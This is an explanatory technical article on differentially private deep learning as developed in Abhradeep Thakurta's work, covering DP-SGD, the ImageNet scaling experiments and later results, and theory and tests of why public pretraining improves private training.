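# Abhradeep Thakurta on scaling differentially private deep learning and public pretraining

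## What is differentially private training, and why does it cost accuracy?

Abhradeep Thakurta is a computer scientist who works on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a computation's result can reveal about any one record in its data. He is at Google DeepMind, according to Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta's *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026). With Raef Bassily and Adam Smith, he wrote *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014), one of the papers behind the private training algorithm now in standard use. Before teaching at Santa Cruz, he was the primary algorithm designer for Apple's deployment of differential privacy on iOS 10, according to USENIX's *Abhradeep Guha Thakurta, University of California, Santa Cruz*. He also co-wrote a long practical guide, *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), with Ponomareva, Hazimeh and others, and a guest post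 with Nicolas Papernot for the US standards agency NIST, *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy*.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit a set of examples. The parameters can pick up facts about individual people as well as general patterns, such as the link between smoking and heart disease, because nothing in ordinary training prevents it. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If every record came from a patient with a certain disease, this reveals that the person has it. In a reconstruction attack, someone recovers the content of a record, sometimes word for word. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of social security numbers recovered from a language model. A longer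 version of the Papernot and Thakurta post, from October 2021, describes how an attacker can use membership inference to reconstruct a record, by guessing candidates until one produces a strong enough membership signal.

A model can do well on new data and still have memorized some of its training data. Papernot and Thakurta call the belief that it can't a common misconception, because performance is measured on average, while privacy has to hold for everyone, including outliers. Removing or blurring identifying details doesn't guarantee privacy either. Researchers re-identified people in film ratings that Netflix had released by matching them with ratings the same people had posted publicly on IMDb. Thakurta helped break InstaHide, a newer informal scheme that encodes training examples to try to hide them. dblp's *Abhradeep Thakurta*, a bibliography of his work, lists him as a co-author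 of the attack.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) puts a condition on the training algorithm itself, whatever the attacker happens to know. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

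In differentially private training, the output is the trained model, so any given model is almost as likely to result from training without Jane Smith's record as with it. The parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) limit how much the two probabilities can differ, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. The model can still learn that smokers have more heart disease, even if that lets someone draw a conclusion about Jane, because it would have learned this without her record.

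One way to understand ε is to convert it into betting odds. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that Jane's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, inspecting the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula, which is at most e^ε if we ignore δ. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most about 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 to 1, which is near certainty. The observer's final confidence also depends on the starting odds. An observer who starts at one in a million, perhaps because they are guessing a secret rather than a yes-or-no fact, can reach at most about 2% confidence even at ε = 10.

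The δ term allows for some failure of the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues explain it with a worst case, an algorithm that exposes each record outright with probability δ. This algorithm would expose δn of n records on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. The Gaussian noise used in practice does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. Kurakin and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁶, which is only about 1/n for their dataset, but they report that a smaller δ would have raised ε only slightly.

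Ponomareva and colleagues note that people typically choose an ε below 1 for simple database statistics, but usually relax this to 10 or less in deep learning. Papernot and Thakurta say that a model accurate enough to deploy often needs a privacy budget "that provides little theoretical guarantees". They list choosing the budget as an obstacle to deployment, along with lost accuracy and the computation required. They advise practitioners to attack their own models to see how much a particular adversary could learn, but not to treat the result as a substitute for the proof. The formal bound covers an adversary with unreasonable powers, such as seeing every intermediate version of the model. In *JAX-Privacy*, a paper on Google's software library for private training, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) say that the leakage testers measure is often far below this bound. But even when an attack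 fails, a better one may exist.

Protection also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one photograph, the stated ε applies to each photograph, and a person who contributed fifty gets much weaker protection. User-level privacy, which covers all of one person's data at once, is a stronger guarantee but harder to achieve.

### One step of DP-SGD

Most private training uses DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Papernot and Thakurta trace it to three papers from 2013 to 2016, the 2014 paper with Bassily and Smith among them. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, finds the direction in parameter space that would reduce the model's average error on the batch, moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. DP-SGD changes the middle of that loop. One step goes as follows:

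1. Sample a batch of examples at random from the dataset.
2. For each example separately, compute its gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the error on that example rises fastest.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm. A gradient five times too long shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction; one already shorter than C stays as it is.
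4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Move the parameters against the noisy sum, scaled by the learning rate.

Clipping each example's gradient to a length of at most C ensures that adding or removing one person's example shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C, so noise on the scale of C can mask the shift. Many non-private training runs also clip, but they clip the average gradient over the batch, which doesn't limit how much one example contributes to that average.

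Each training step leaks a little private information. The random part of this leakage partly cancels across steps, so the total ε grows roughly with √T over T steps. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches holding 1% of the data. ε was 1.26 after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and 2.55 after 400, so four times as much training about doubled it. The older method of adding up privacy losses would have given 9.34 and 24.22 for the same runs, because its upper bound on the leakage was looser.

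Random sampling also helps keep the totals manageable. Jane's record is missing from most batches, and an observer doesn't know which ones, so most steps can reveal nothing about her. Kurakin and colleagues explain that if each batch holds k of the n examples, the noise needed for a given level of privacy shrinks to k/n of what it would otherwise be. A batch of 1,024 from ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images is less than a tenth of one percent of the data, so the reduction is large.

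The privacy guarantee depends on the sampling being truly random and secret. Much training code instead shuffles the dataset once per epoch and reads it in order, because random access to huge datasets is awkward. Papernot and Thakurta pointed to this habit in 2021. McKenna and colleagues later said more bluntly that substituting shuffling for random sampling makes no meaningful difference to accuracy but invalidates the stated guarantee. The flaw is hard to notice because a model tends to train smoothly and score well even when its privacy mechanism is broken.

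### Where the accuracy goes

One step of a real training run shows the difficulty. Kurakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, on ImageNet with C = 1, σ = 0.42 and batches of 1,024. Ten epochs gave ε = 13.2. A standard ResNet-18 with 1,000 output classes has about 11.7 million parameters, with roughly 11.2 million in its convolutional layers and 0.5 million in the final classifier.

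The noise has a standard deviation of 0.42 on each of the 11.7 million parameters. The length of a random vector grows with the square root of its number of coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.42 × √11,700,000 ≈ 1,440. The signal is the sum of 1,024 gradients, none longer than 1, so its length can't exceed 1,024. It reaches that maximum only if every gradient has length 1 and points in the same direction. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the sum would have a length of about √1,024 = 32. The actual length will be somewhere between 32 and 1,024, so the noise is longer than the signal.

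Training could still succeed, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly averages out, while a consistent signal accumulates. Over 100 steps, the noise adds up to a length of about 14,400, whereas a gradient that held steady at full strength would add up to 102,400. Ten epochs here take roughly 12,500 steps, which leaves a lot of room for averaging. Very little of the noise lies along the gradient's direction, but most of it pushes the parameters sideways, to places where the next gradient is different and less useful. In practice, the network classified only 6.9% of images correctly in this setting.

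A formula from Abadi and colleagues, which *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) restates, gives a more general picture. It is enough to choose

σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

where q is the fraction of the data in each batch and c is a constant. Multiply this σ by C√p to get the length of the noise for a model with p parameters, then divide by qnC, the greatest possible length of the summed gradients. The batch fraction and the clipping norm cancel, and the ratio of noise to signal comes out proportional to

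√(p · T · log(1/δ)) / (n · ε).

The noise therefore matters more for bigger models and longer training runs, and less with more data or a larger ε. The formula strictly holds only when ε is small relative to q²T, and the ImageNet run is almost certainly outside that range, so the formula can indicate the direction of each effect but not predict accuracies.

The dependence on n is encouraging. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation a private model can come close to a non-private one, so the useful question is how much of each a given task needs. Papernot and Thakurta describe cases where privacy helps accuracy, since a DP algorithm that does well on its training data is guaranteed to do well on new data too. That guarantee is less useful when the noise has already ruined performance on the training data, as it did here.

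More data about common cases also won't improve accuracy equally for everyone. A model has to learn a rare disease from a handful of patients, and DP by design limits how much any handful of records can influence the model. Papernot and Thakurta use this medical example to explain why accuracy drops on data with many rare types. An average accuracy figure can hide poor performance on those rare types.

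### Why it is slow

DP-SGD also needs more computing time, mainly to compute a separate gradient for every example in step 2 rather than to add noise. By default, frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow return only one gradient for the whole batch. They are fast because they process the batch with large matrix operations, but those operations sum the examples' contributions along the way, which leaves no individual gradients to clip.

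Processing examples one at a time gives up the hardware's parallelism and makes a batch of N examples up to N times slower. Computing all the gradients in parallel is faster but takes a lot of memory. For ResNet-18 with a batch of 1,024, the gradients would take up about 48 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A more efficient method uses one backward pass (the stage that computes gradients) to find only the length of each example's gradient, and a second to compute the sum with each example's contribution already scaled down. Kurakin and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly one and a half times as much computation as ordinary training.

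Papernot and Thakurta wrote in 2021 that recent software had "mostly mitigated" the overhead, which was somewhat generous at the time. A few months later, Thakurta and his co-authors on the ImageNet paper warned that the overhead of existing implementations could be prohibitive in production. On a small image benchmark, they found that private training with one popular library, TensorFlow Privacy, took about ten times as long as non-private training with the same library. Their own code, written in Google's JAX framework, had much less overhead, taking 555 seconds per epoch for Resnet-18 on ImageNet, compared with 276 without privacy. The 2021 claim has since become more accurate for some kinds of model. In tests on a single consumer graphics card, McKenna and colleagues found that private training ran at 62 to 75% of ordinary speed for transformers, the design behind most language models,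 and at 80 to 100% for state space models, another design for sequences. Convolutional networks, the family that includes Resnet-18, slowed the most, to 41 to 50% of ordinary speed.

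## How close did the ImageNet experiment come to ordinary accuracy?

Before 2022, most research on private training used small benchmarks such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Kurakin and colleagues chose the harder ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because it requires a large network and because other researchers could use the same data to improve on the result. Their best private model classified 47.9% of images correctly, with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with about 71% for the same network trained without privacy. Switching from ordinary training to DP-SGD and changing little else gives an accuracy of only a few percent.

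Most of the work was trial and error, so speed mattered. JAX can automatically turn the formula for one example's clipped gradient into code that handles a whole batch in parallel. On CIFAR-10, private training took 1.47 seconds per epoch in JAX, compared with 2.64 in Opacus, a library for PyTorch, and 11.80 in TensorFlow Privacy. On ImageNet, private training in JAX took about twice as long as ordinary training. Even so, a 70-epoch private run of Resnet-18 takes about 11 hours on eight V100 graphics cards, and trying seven learning rates takes about three days. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) also used JAX in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, but found that each update of a Resnet-50 variant on one of Google's TPU chips took about nine times as long with DP-SGD as without it.

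Kurakin and colleagues also had to replace the batch normalization that resnets normally use. Batch normalization rescales values inside the network using averages over the whole batch, so one person's photograph affects the gradients of every other photograph in the batch, and clipping each gradient no longer limits that person's influence. The replacement, group normalization, uses only values from the same image.

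### The five observations

**Smaller networks did better at low ε.** After ten epochs at ε = 13.2, Resnet-18 reached 6.9% accuracy and the larger Resnet-50 reached 5.0%. Resnet-18 was also ahead at ε = 4.6 and ε = 71. Resnet-50 overtook it only when there was almost no noise, at an ε somewhere between ten million and one billion. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the greater total noise in a larger network. They note that earlier work on fine-tuning language models found the opposite, and guess this is because fine-tuning takes place in fewer dimensions.

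The same runs suggest that clipping caused little of the accuracy loss. With clipping and almost no noise, Resnet-18 reached 56.4% accuracy in ten epochs, compared with 58.7% in ordinary training.

**At a fixed ε, training for more epochs improved accuracy more than lowering the noise.** At ε = 4.57, Resnet-18's accuracy rose from 3.6% after 10 epochs to 7.6% after 90, even though the longer run needed more noise at each step. At ε = 71.5, it rose from 10.5% to 17.8%. This is probably because ε is very sensitive to the noise multiplier σ in this range. Over ten epochs, doubling σ from 0.28 to 0.56 cut ε from 71 to 4.6, so a little extra noise allows much more training at the same ε. Kurakin and colleagues write that accuracy stops improving between 40 and 70 epochs, but their detailed results show it still rising slightly at 90 for both privacy levels.

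**The clipping norm and learning rate need tuning together.** Once the clipping norm C is small enough to clip most gradients, halving it halves both the signal and the noise, so doubling the learning rate gives roughly the same update as before. Many pairs of values therefore work about equally well, although a tiny C with a huge learning rate makes training unstable. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this procedure:

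1. Find settings that work well without privacy, for example on a public dataset, and note the learning rate.
2. Keep that learning rate, add no noise, and try different clipping norms. Pick the smallest one that leaves accuracy close to the non-private level.
3. Fix that clipping norm, set the noise to meet the privacy budget, and search for a new learning rate.
4. Search near the resulting pair of values for a further small gain.

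**Very large batches helped if the number of epochs rose too.** A bigger batch contains more signal, but it also uses more of the data at each step. That weakens privacy unless σ goes up, though σ usually has to rise by less than the signal does. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 meant raising σ from 0.88 to 2.49, but the signal-to-noise ratio still rose from 0.06 to 1.75. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, the ratio rose only from 0.05 to 0.20.

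Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ImageNet by raising the batch size from 1,024 to 65,536 and the number of epochs from 10 to 640. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% while ε fell from 980 million to 67,000, though they say none of these ε values is acceptable for privacy. Their other runs are more useful for comparison. Training for ten epochs with a batch size of 1,024 reached 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2, while a batch size of 4,096 reached 12.0% at the stricter ε = 10. Processing all of ImageNet in one batch would take more than 9,000 processors in parallel, so for large batches they added up the gradients from many small batches before each update.

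Public pretraining helped most. Kurakin and colleagues first trained Resnet-18 without privacy on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of landscapes and buildings, until it classified 55% of them correctly. They then replaced its classifier with a randomly initialized one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and continued training on ImageNet with DP-SGD. Many ImageNet classes are animals, which Places365 doesn't cover, so they considered the pairing a reasonable stand-in for a real case where the public and private data differ.

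### From 20.6% to 47.9%

The best result combined pretraining, long training, a large batch and freezing, which means leaving some of the pretrained layers unchanged. Resnet-18 has an input layer, four groups of convolutional layers and a final classifier. These are the results after 70 epochs at ε = 10:

| Starting point | Frozen groups | Batch size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 4,096 | 20.6% |
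| Places365 | none | 4,096 | 37.7% |
| Places365 | three | 4,096 | 40.7% |
| Places365 | three | 16,384 | 45.0% |
| Places365 | three | 65,536 | 47.9% |
| Places365 | three | 262,144 | 41.7% |

Pretraining contributed 17.1 of the 27.3 points gained between the first row and the best one, freezing contributed 3.0, and the larger batch contributed 7.2. The split might differ if the changes were made in another order.

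The later layers of a Resnet are much wider than the early ones, so freezing three of the four groups still leaves most of the parameters trainable. In a standard Resnet-18, the last group and the classifier hold about three quarters of all the parameters. The length of the noise vector therefore shrank by only about 13%, so the benefit probably came less from reducing the noise than from keeping it out of the early layers.

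Freezing all four groups and training only the classifier gave the best accuracy, 33.5%, for a ten-epoch run at a batch size of 4,096. But longer training or larger batches never raised its accuracy much past 38%. Even without privacy, a classifier using fixed Places365 features reached only 41.7%.

Too few updates may explain the drop in the last row of the table. Seventy epochs allow about 22,000 updates with a batch of 4,096, but only about 1,400 with 65,536 and 340 with 262,144. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that the largest batches needed more epochs than they had tried.

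### How large was the gap?

In their abstract, Kurakin and colleagues compare the 47.9% accuracy of their private Resnet-18 with the 75% that they mistakenly say "the same network" can reach without privacy. Their own tables give 75% for Resnet-50 and 70.8% for Resnet-18, so the gap is about 23 points, not 27. *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification*, a blog post on the project (Kurakin and Geambasu, 2022), gives a better comparison, with 70% for a similar non-private model.

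Even 23 points overstates the effect of DP-SGD alone, because the 70.8% model trained all its layers from scratch. When Kurakin and colleagues fine-tuned the Places365 model without privacy, with the same three groups frozen, it reached 66.7%, about 19 points above the private result. That gap is a better measure of the accuracy lost to clipping and noise, but the 23-point gap is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use DP at all, since without it they would have no reason to freeze most of the network.

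The gap was much smaller on the easier problem of training only the classifier. Private training reached 38.1% accuracy at best, and ordinary training reached 41.7%. The Places365 features weren't good enough for either to do well, so the obvious next step was to find better ones.

### Later results with pretraining

De and colleagues pretrained on much larger datasets, two internal Google collections called JFT-300M and JFT-4B, with 300 million and 4 billion labelled images. At ε = 8, they reached 81.3% on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M and 86.7% with a stronger network pretrained on JFT-4B. The stronger network reached 88.5% when they fine-tuned it without privacy, so the gap was down to 1.8 points. At ε = 0.5, a much stronger privacy guarantee, it still reached 83.8%.

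An earlier version of that work used a copy of JFT-300M that had been checked for duplicates of ImageNet's test images but not of its training images. Some of the "private" training images could therefore have been in the pretraining data, where DP did not protect them. De and colleagues repeated the experiments with a copy checked for both, and several results improved. They think the check also removed low-quality images.

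Mehta, Thakurta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, pretrained a large vision transformer on JFT-4B and reached 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 1 and 81.7% at ε = 4. In a later post, *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification*, Mehta and Krichene (2023) report that the gap with non-private accuracy at ε = 10 narrowed as the model and the pretraining dataset grew. They got good results by training only the last layer, initializing its weights to zero and using large batches.

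Training one layer takes little enough compute to allow more elaborate optimization methods than DP-SGD, which the same group explored in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022). Logistic regression, the usual way to train a final classifier, did better than least-squares regression without privacy but worse with it. Methods that use the curvature of the loss also have to keep that curvature private, which requires far more noise for logistic regression. The group instead used the covariance of the image features. This depends only on the images, so they could add noise to it once and reuse it for every class and step.

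Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that this approach reached 88% at ε = 8. They then reached 88.5% themselves, using a network with 947 million parameters pretrained on JFT-4B. Without privacy, the same network scored only 1.4 points higher.

### Later results from scratch

Progress without pretraining has been much slower. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with NF-ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 that doesn't need batch normalization. They compare this with the 6.9% that Kurakin and colleagues got at ε = 13.2, but the earlier paper also includes a from-scratch result of 20.6% at ε = 10, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

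One of the most useful changes De and colleagues made was to average the gradients from several altered copies of each photograph before clipping. Ordinary training often crops or flips each photograph at random, but in private training this made accuracy worse, probably because it made the gradients more variable. With averaging, each photograph still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the change raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4%.

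Sander and colleagues (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, later reached 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet when training from scratch, also at ε = 8. They searched for good settings in low-compute runs and used the results to predict what would work in one high-compute run. Their accuracy is still only about half the 75% that an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches.

According to Shanmugam and colleagues, the best reported from-scratch results on ImageNet by August 2026 came from DiSK, a method that filters out noise by combining gradients from successive steps. They tested a different method on smaller benchmarks. It relies on the useful part of a layer's gradient lying mostly in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. After adding the noise, they adjust the gradient so that every direction has equal strength, which stops the largest noisy directions from dominating. This does not weaken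 the privacy guarantee, but it makes training worse with small batches, because the noise already hides the useful directions. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, which also used a filter across steps, was 50.3%, well below the 73.5% that De and colleagues had reached at the same ε.

### Are smaller models really better?

On ImageNet, Berrada and colleagues privately trained only the last layer of each model, so they added no noise to the other layers. The 947-million-parameter model beat a 255-million-parameter model by 1.5 points at ε = 8, which shows the value of better features. This result seems to contradict the first of the five observations, but it provides little evidence about how well a large network trains with noise.

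De and colleagues have more direct evidence. When they fine-tuned every layer of several pretrained networks on ImageNet, the deeper ones did better. They also trained networks of different depths from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy as ε grew. The deeper networks learned more slowly, but some later overtook the shallow ones. Averaging over 16 altered copies of each image sped up the deeper networks enough that a 40-layer one was well ahead of a 16-layer one by ε = 8. In a separate test at ε = 1, the 16-layer network was very slightly better.

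Kurakin and colleagues compared their two networks after only ten epochs, with small batches and without the extra copies, which all favor a small network. Their observation seems right for short, noisy runs and strict privacy budgets, but it is not a good general rule.

### Privacy costs and luck

The reported ε values leave out the privacy loss from tuning. Kurakin and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each result in their comparison of frozen layers, then reported the best accuracy. All seven runs and the choice between them used the private data, but ε covers only one run. By the simplest accounting, seven runs at ε = 10 add up to ε = 70. More careful accounting would give a lower total, but still more than 10. The researchers acknowledge that their tuning procedure doesn't preserve privacy and leave a private version to future work. De and colleagues don't count tuning either.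 This does no harm with ImageNet, which is public, but a hospital that tuned a model on patient records in the same way would give its patients a weaker guarantee than it stated.

De and colleagues also shuffled their data, but their privacy calculation assumed random sampling, so their stated ε isn't strictly proven. To check their code, they trained a million small models on MNIST for each of several settings and attacked them. At a stated ε of 8, the strongest attack showed that the true ε was at least 4.3, which is consistent with the claim.

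A tighter method of computing ε can also make a result look better even if the training is identical, as Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. Berrada and colleagues used a newer method than De and colleagues, so a small part of the rise from 86.7% to 88.5% may have come from the change in method.

Luck may also have affected the results, because private training adds randomness and few groups can afford to repeat a large run. De and colleagues used a single random seed for ImageNet. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) retested 11 recent techniques for private image classification. They could reproduce the original results of all 11, but only seven fully delivered the promised improvement on new datasets or networks.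 The problems they found in the others included results from a single run and a failure to test each change separately. Luck probably doesn't explain the rise from 20.6% to 32.4%. It could more easily explain Resnet-18's 1.9-point lead over Resnet-50, although Resnet-18 also led at the two neighboring privacy levels.

Results with pretraining are hard to compare because nearly every group used different public data. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend a few standard pretraining datasets, and they would keep training on ImageNet from scratch as a test of how far private training lags behind ordinary training. For models with unrestricted pretraining, they suggest a comparison with a model that has never seen the private data and therefore has ε = 0. If that model is just as accurate, the private training has not improved accuracy.

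## Why does public pretraining help private training so much?

Pretraining on public data also helps non-private models, but often by much less. Ganesh, Haghifam and six colleagues, including Thakurta, tried to explain the difference in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023). Their main example uses another group's results on E2E, a dataset for turning table entries about restaurants into short descriptions. The results are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches descriptions written by people.

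| | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on public text | 69.46 | 63.19 | 61.52 |
| Trained from scratch | 65.73 | 24.25 | 15.46 |
| Gain from pretraining | 3.73 | 38.94 | 46.06 |

The usual explanation for why pretraining helps is transfer learning, in which a model learns general skills, such as grammar, and reuses them on the new task. Without privacy, those skills added less than 4 points here. They seem unlikely to add 39 points at ε = 8, so Ganesh and colleagues suspect a separate cause.

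E2E is an unusually striking case, though. On DART, a more varied table-to-text dataset, pretraining added 15.99 points without privacy and 27.29 at ε = 8. The non-private gain on E2E may be tiny partly because a model trained from scratch already does well there. Transfer learning could also help more when there is noise. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves for a two-layer network that private training needs a stronger signal relative to the noise in the data, and that better features can provide it.

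### Choosing a basin

Ganesh and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the model's error. The landscape has many basins, regions within which ordinary gradient descent leads to the same low point. They hypothesize that training first selects a basin and then, in a much easier second phase, descends to the bottom.

On this view, noise does the most damage in the first phase. The gradient toward the best basin may be small at the start, so noise can easily send the model toward a worse one. Even a little public data can guide the choice of basin, because training on it requires no added noise. Private data is better for the descent, because there is more of it and it comes from the right distribution.

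They compare the first phase to finding the k coins most likely to land heads among d coins. This takes about log d flips of each coin without privacy, and at least about √k · log d with DP. The two figures are the same when k = 1, so the comparison works better if training makes many choices at once than if it picks a single basin.

### A loss that needs both kinds of data

To show that such a gap can exist, Ganesh and colleagues built a loss function with two groups of parameters, θ₁ with p⁴ coordinates and θ₂ with p coordinates, where p can be any positive whole number. Each example also has two parts, d₁ and d₂, and the task is essentially to estimate the average of each. The loss is

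ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁; d₁) + p · q(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂; d₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ grow with the squared distance between the parameters and the data. The function q acts as a switch. It equals 1 when θ₁ is inside the basin and falls to 0 farther away, where θ₂ has no effect on the loss. Training therefore has to get θ₁ roughly right before it can learn anything about θ₂.

There are p public examples and p² private ones, with ε = 1. In the worst case, estimating an average from n examples leaves an error of about 1/n without privacy. With privacy, the error is about m/(ε²n²) + 1/n, where m is the number of coordinates. Here are the errors for p = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms:

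| | 10 public examples | 100 private examples |
|---|---|---|
| First phase: 10,000 coordinates | 1/10 = 0.1 | 10⁴/100² = 1 |
| Second phase: 10 coordinates, error multiplied by 10 | 10 × 1/10 = 1 | 10 × (10/100² + 1/100) = 0.11 |

Each dataset is inadequate for one phase. Theorem 2.1 proves that the error with either dataset alone stays above a fixed constant, no matter how large p is. Pretraining on the public examples and then running DP-SGD on the private ones gives an error of about 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21 in this example, and this error shrinks roughly as 1/p.

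In the proof, a single gradient step on the public data moves θ₁ to the average of the public examples, which is almost certainly inside the basin. θ₂ stays where it is, because the switch was off. DP-SGD then fits θ₂, but it adds noise to all p⁴ coordinates of θ₁, which could undo the pretraining. Ganesh and colleagues avoid this by assuming that distances in fine-tuning are much smaller than in pretraining, around p^(−5/2) or less (about 0.003 for p = 10). DP-SGD can then take steps so small that θ₁ barely moves.

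The theorem also supports the idea of basins less than it might seem. The basin in the construction is a shell around the origin, and any θ₁ of about the right length lies inside it. Even if private training gets into the shell, it fails because it can't find the right point among so many dimensions. Ganesh and colleagues also prove a version with a quadratic loss, which is convex and has only one low point. It confines the parameters to a bounded region, since otherwise pretraining would need a huge number of tiny steps. The result depends on a high-dimensional problem followed by a low-dimensional one and doesn't need separate basins.

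Theorem 2.2 covers public data from a different distribution. Here d₂ is zero in every public example, so no amount of public data gives information about θ₂. Pretraining still works because it ignores d₂, and d₁ has the same distribution in both datasets. Real mismatches may also affect the part of the data that pretraining uses. In another theoretical model, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows that the error after private fine-tuning increases as the public and private features diverge, and that pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch.

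### In what sense is public data necessary?

The word "necessary" in the paper's title overstates Theorem 2.1. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that either p² public examples or p⁵ private examples would be enough on their own (100 or 100,000 when p = 10). They suggest a weaker reading, that a little public data greatly reduces the number of private examples needed.

Even that saving is smaller than it looks from their figures. By the error formula above, about p^2.5 private examples would bring the first-phase error down to 1/p. For p = 10 that is 316 examples, since 10⁴/316² ≈ 0.1, so ten public examples save a little over 200 private ones. The public data cuts the private data needed by a factor of about √p, which is large only when p is large. In the setting of Theorem 2.2, enough private data would still suffice by itself, but no amount of public data would.

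The benefit also depends on the structure of the problem. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (2024) shows that under pure DP (δ = 0), a public dataset of limited size gives essentially no advantage for some convex problems once the number of parameters exceeds about nε.

### Is early noise more harmful?

Ganesh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on CIFAR-10 by changing when a network saw public data. The network trained for 60 epochs with DP-SGD on 58,000 private images and for 200 epochs without noise on 2,000 public images. (These add up to all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, which would leave none for testing, so the numbers are probably a mistake.) Accuracy was highest when all the public epochs came before private training, although putting more than 100 of them first added little. The pattern was the same with 30 epochs on 20,000 images from CINIC-10, a dataset that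 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs from the same ten classes.

This fits the hypothesis, but overfitting could also explain it. Even without privacy noise, a network that ends its training with many epochs on only 2,000 images may overfit to them and forget some of what it learned from the other 58,000. Ganesh and colleagues don't report the noise-free comparison that would separate the two effects.

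In a cleaner second test, they kept the total ε fixed and reduced the noise in either the first or the last epoch of private training. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first epoch and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 3, the figures were 49.6% and 48.0%. At ε = 1, they were 46.7% and 46.3%, each with a margin of 0.3 points, so there was no clear difference.

The direction of the effect is notable because reducing noise near the end works better in convex problems. But if early noise were the main obstacle, the advantage should probably be largest at ε = 1, where noise is highest. Perhaps one quieter epoch wasn't enough to settle on a basin when the others were so noisy. The networks were also far from the best available, since De and colleagues had reached 81.4% at ε = 8 without pretraining.

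The best time to reduce noise may also depend on details such as the learning rate. Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to spend privacy*, optimize the noise at every step, accounting for how later steps amplify or dampen it. Their schedules beat constant noise in a test where the learning rate periodically restarted, but a schedule that simply followed the learning rate worked about as well.

Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, tested the hypothesis more directly and got the opposite result. They split 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 into an early and a late phase, and tried all four combinations of ordinary SGD and DP-SGD, with ε ≈ 7. The method used in the late phase determined the final loss. Networks that switched from DP-SGD to SGD recovered almost completely, while those that switched from SGD to DP-SGD got worse and ended up about as bad as networks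 trained privately throughout.

This is good evidence that training can recover from a noisy start and that DP-SGD can struggle even from a good one. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in practice, because the good start lasted only 15 epochs for a small network and three for ResNet-18. The late phase also had an obvious advantage, since it covered 27 of ResNet-18's 30 epochs. In Ganesh and colleagues' test, the period with less noise was the same length in both cases.

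### Do private models end up in a different basin?

To look at basins more directly, Ganesh and colleagues trained three copies of a speech recognition network on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The first was a reference model, trained on all the data without privacy for 100,000 steps. The second was trained only with privacy, on 90% of the data for 20,000 steps. The third was trained on the other 10% without privacy for 10,000 steps, then on the 90% with privacy for 1,000 steps. The second and third models both had ε = 9.8.

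The pretrained private model ended up a distance of 671 from the reference model in parameter space, compared with 1,738 for the purely private one. Ganesh and colleagues then measured the loss across the plane through all three models. The pretrained private model was in the same basin as the reference model, while a ridge of high loss separated the purely private model from both.

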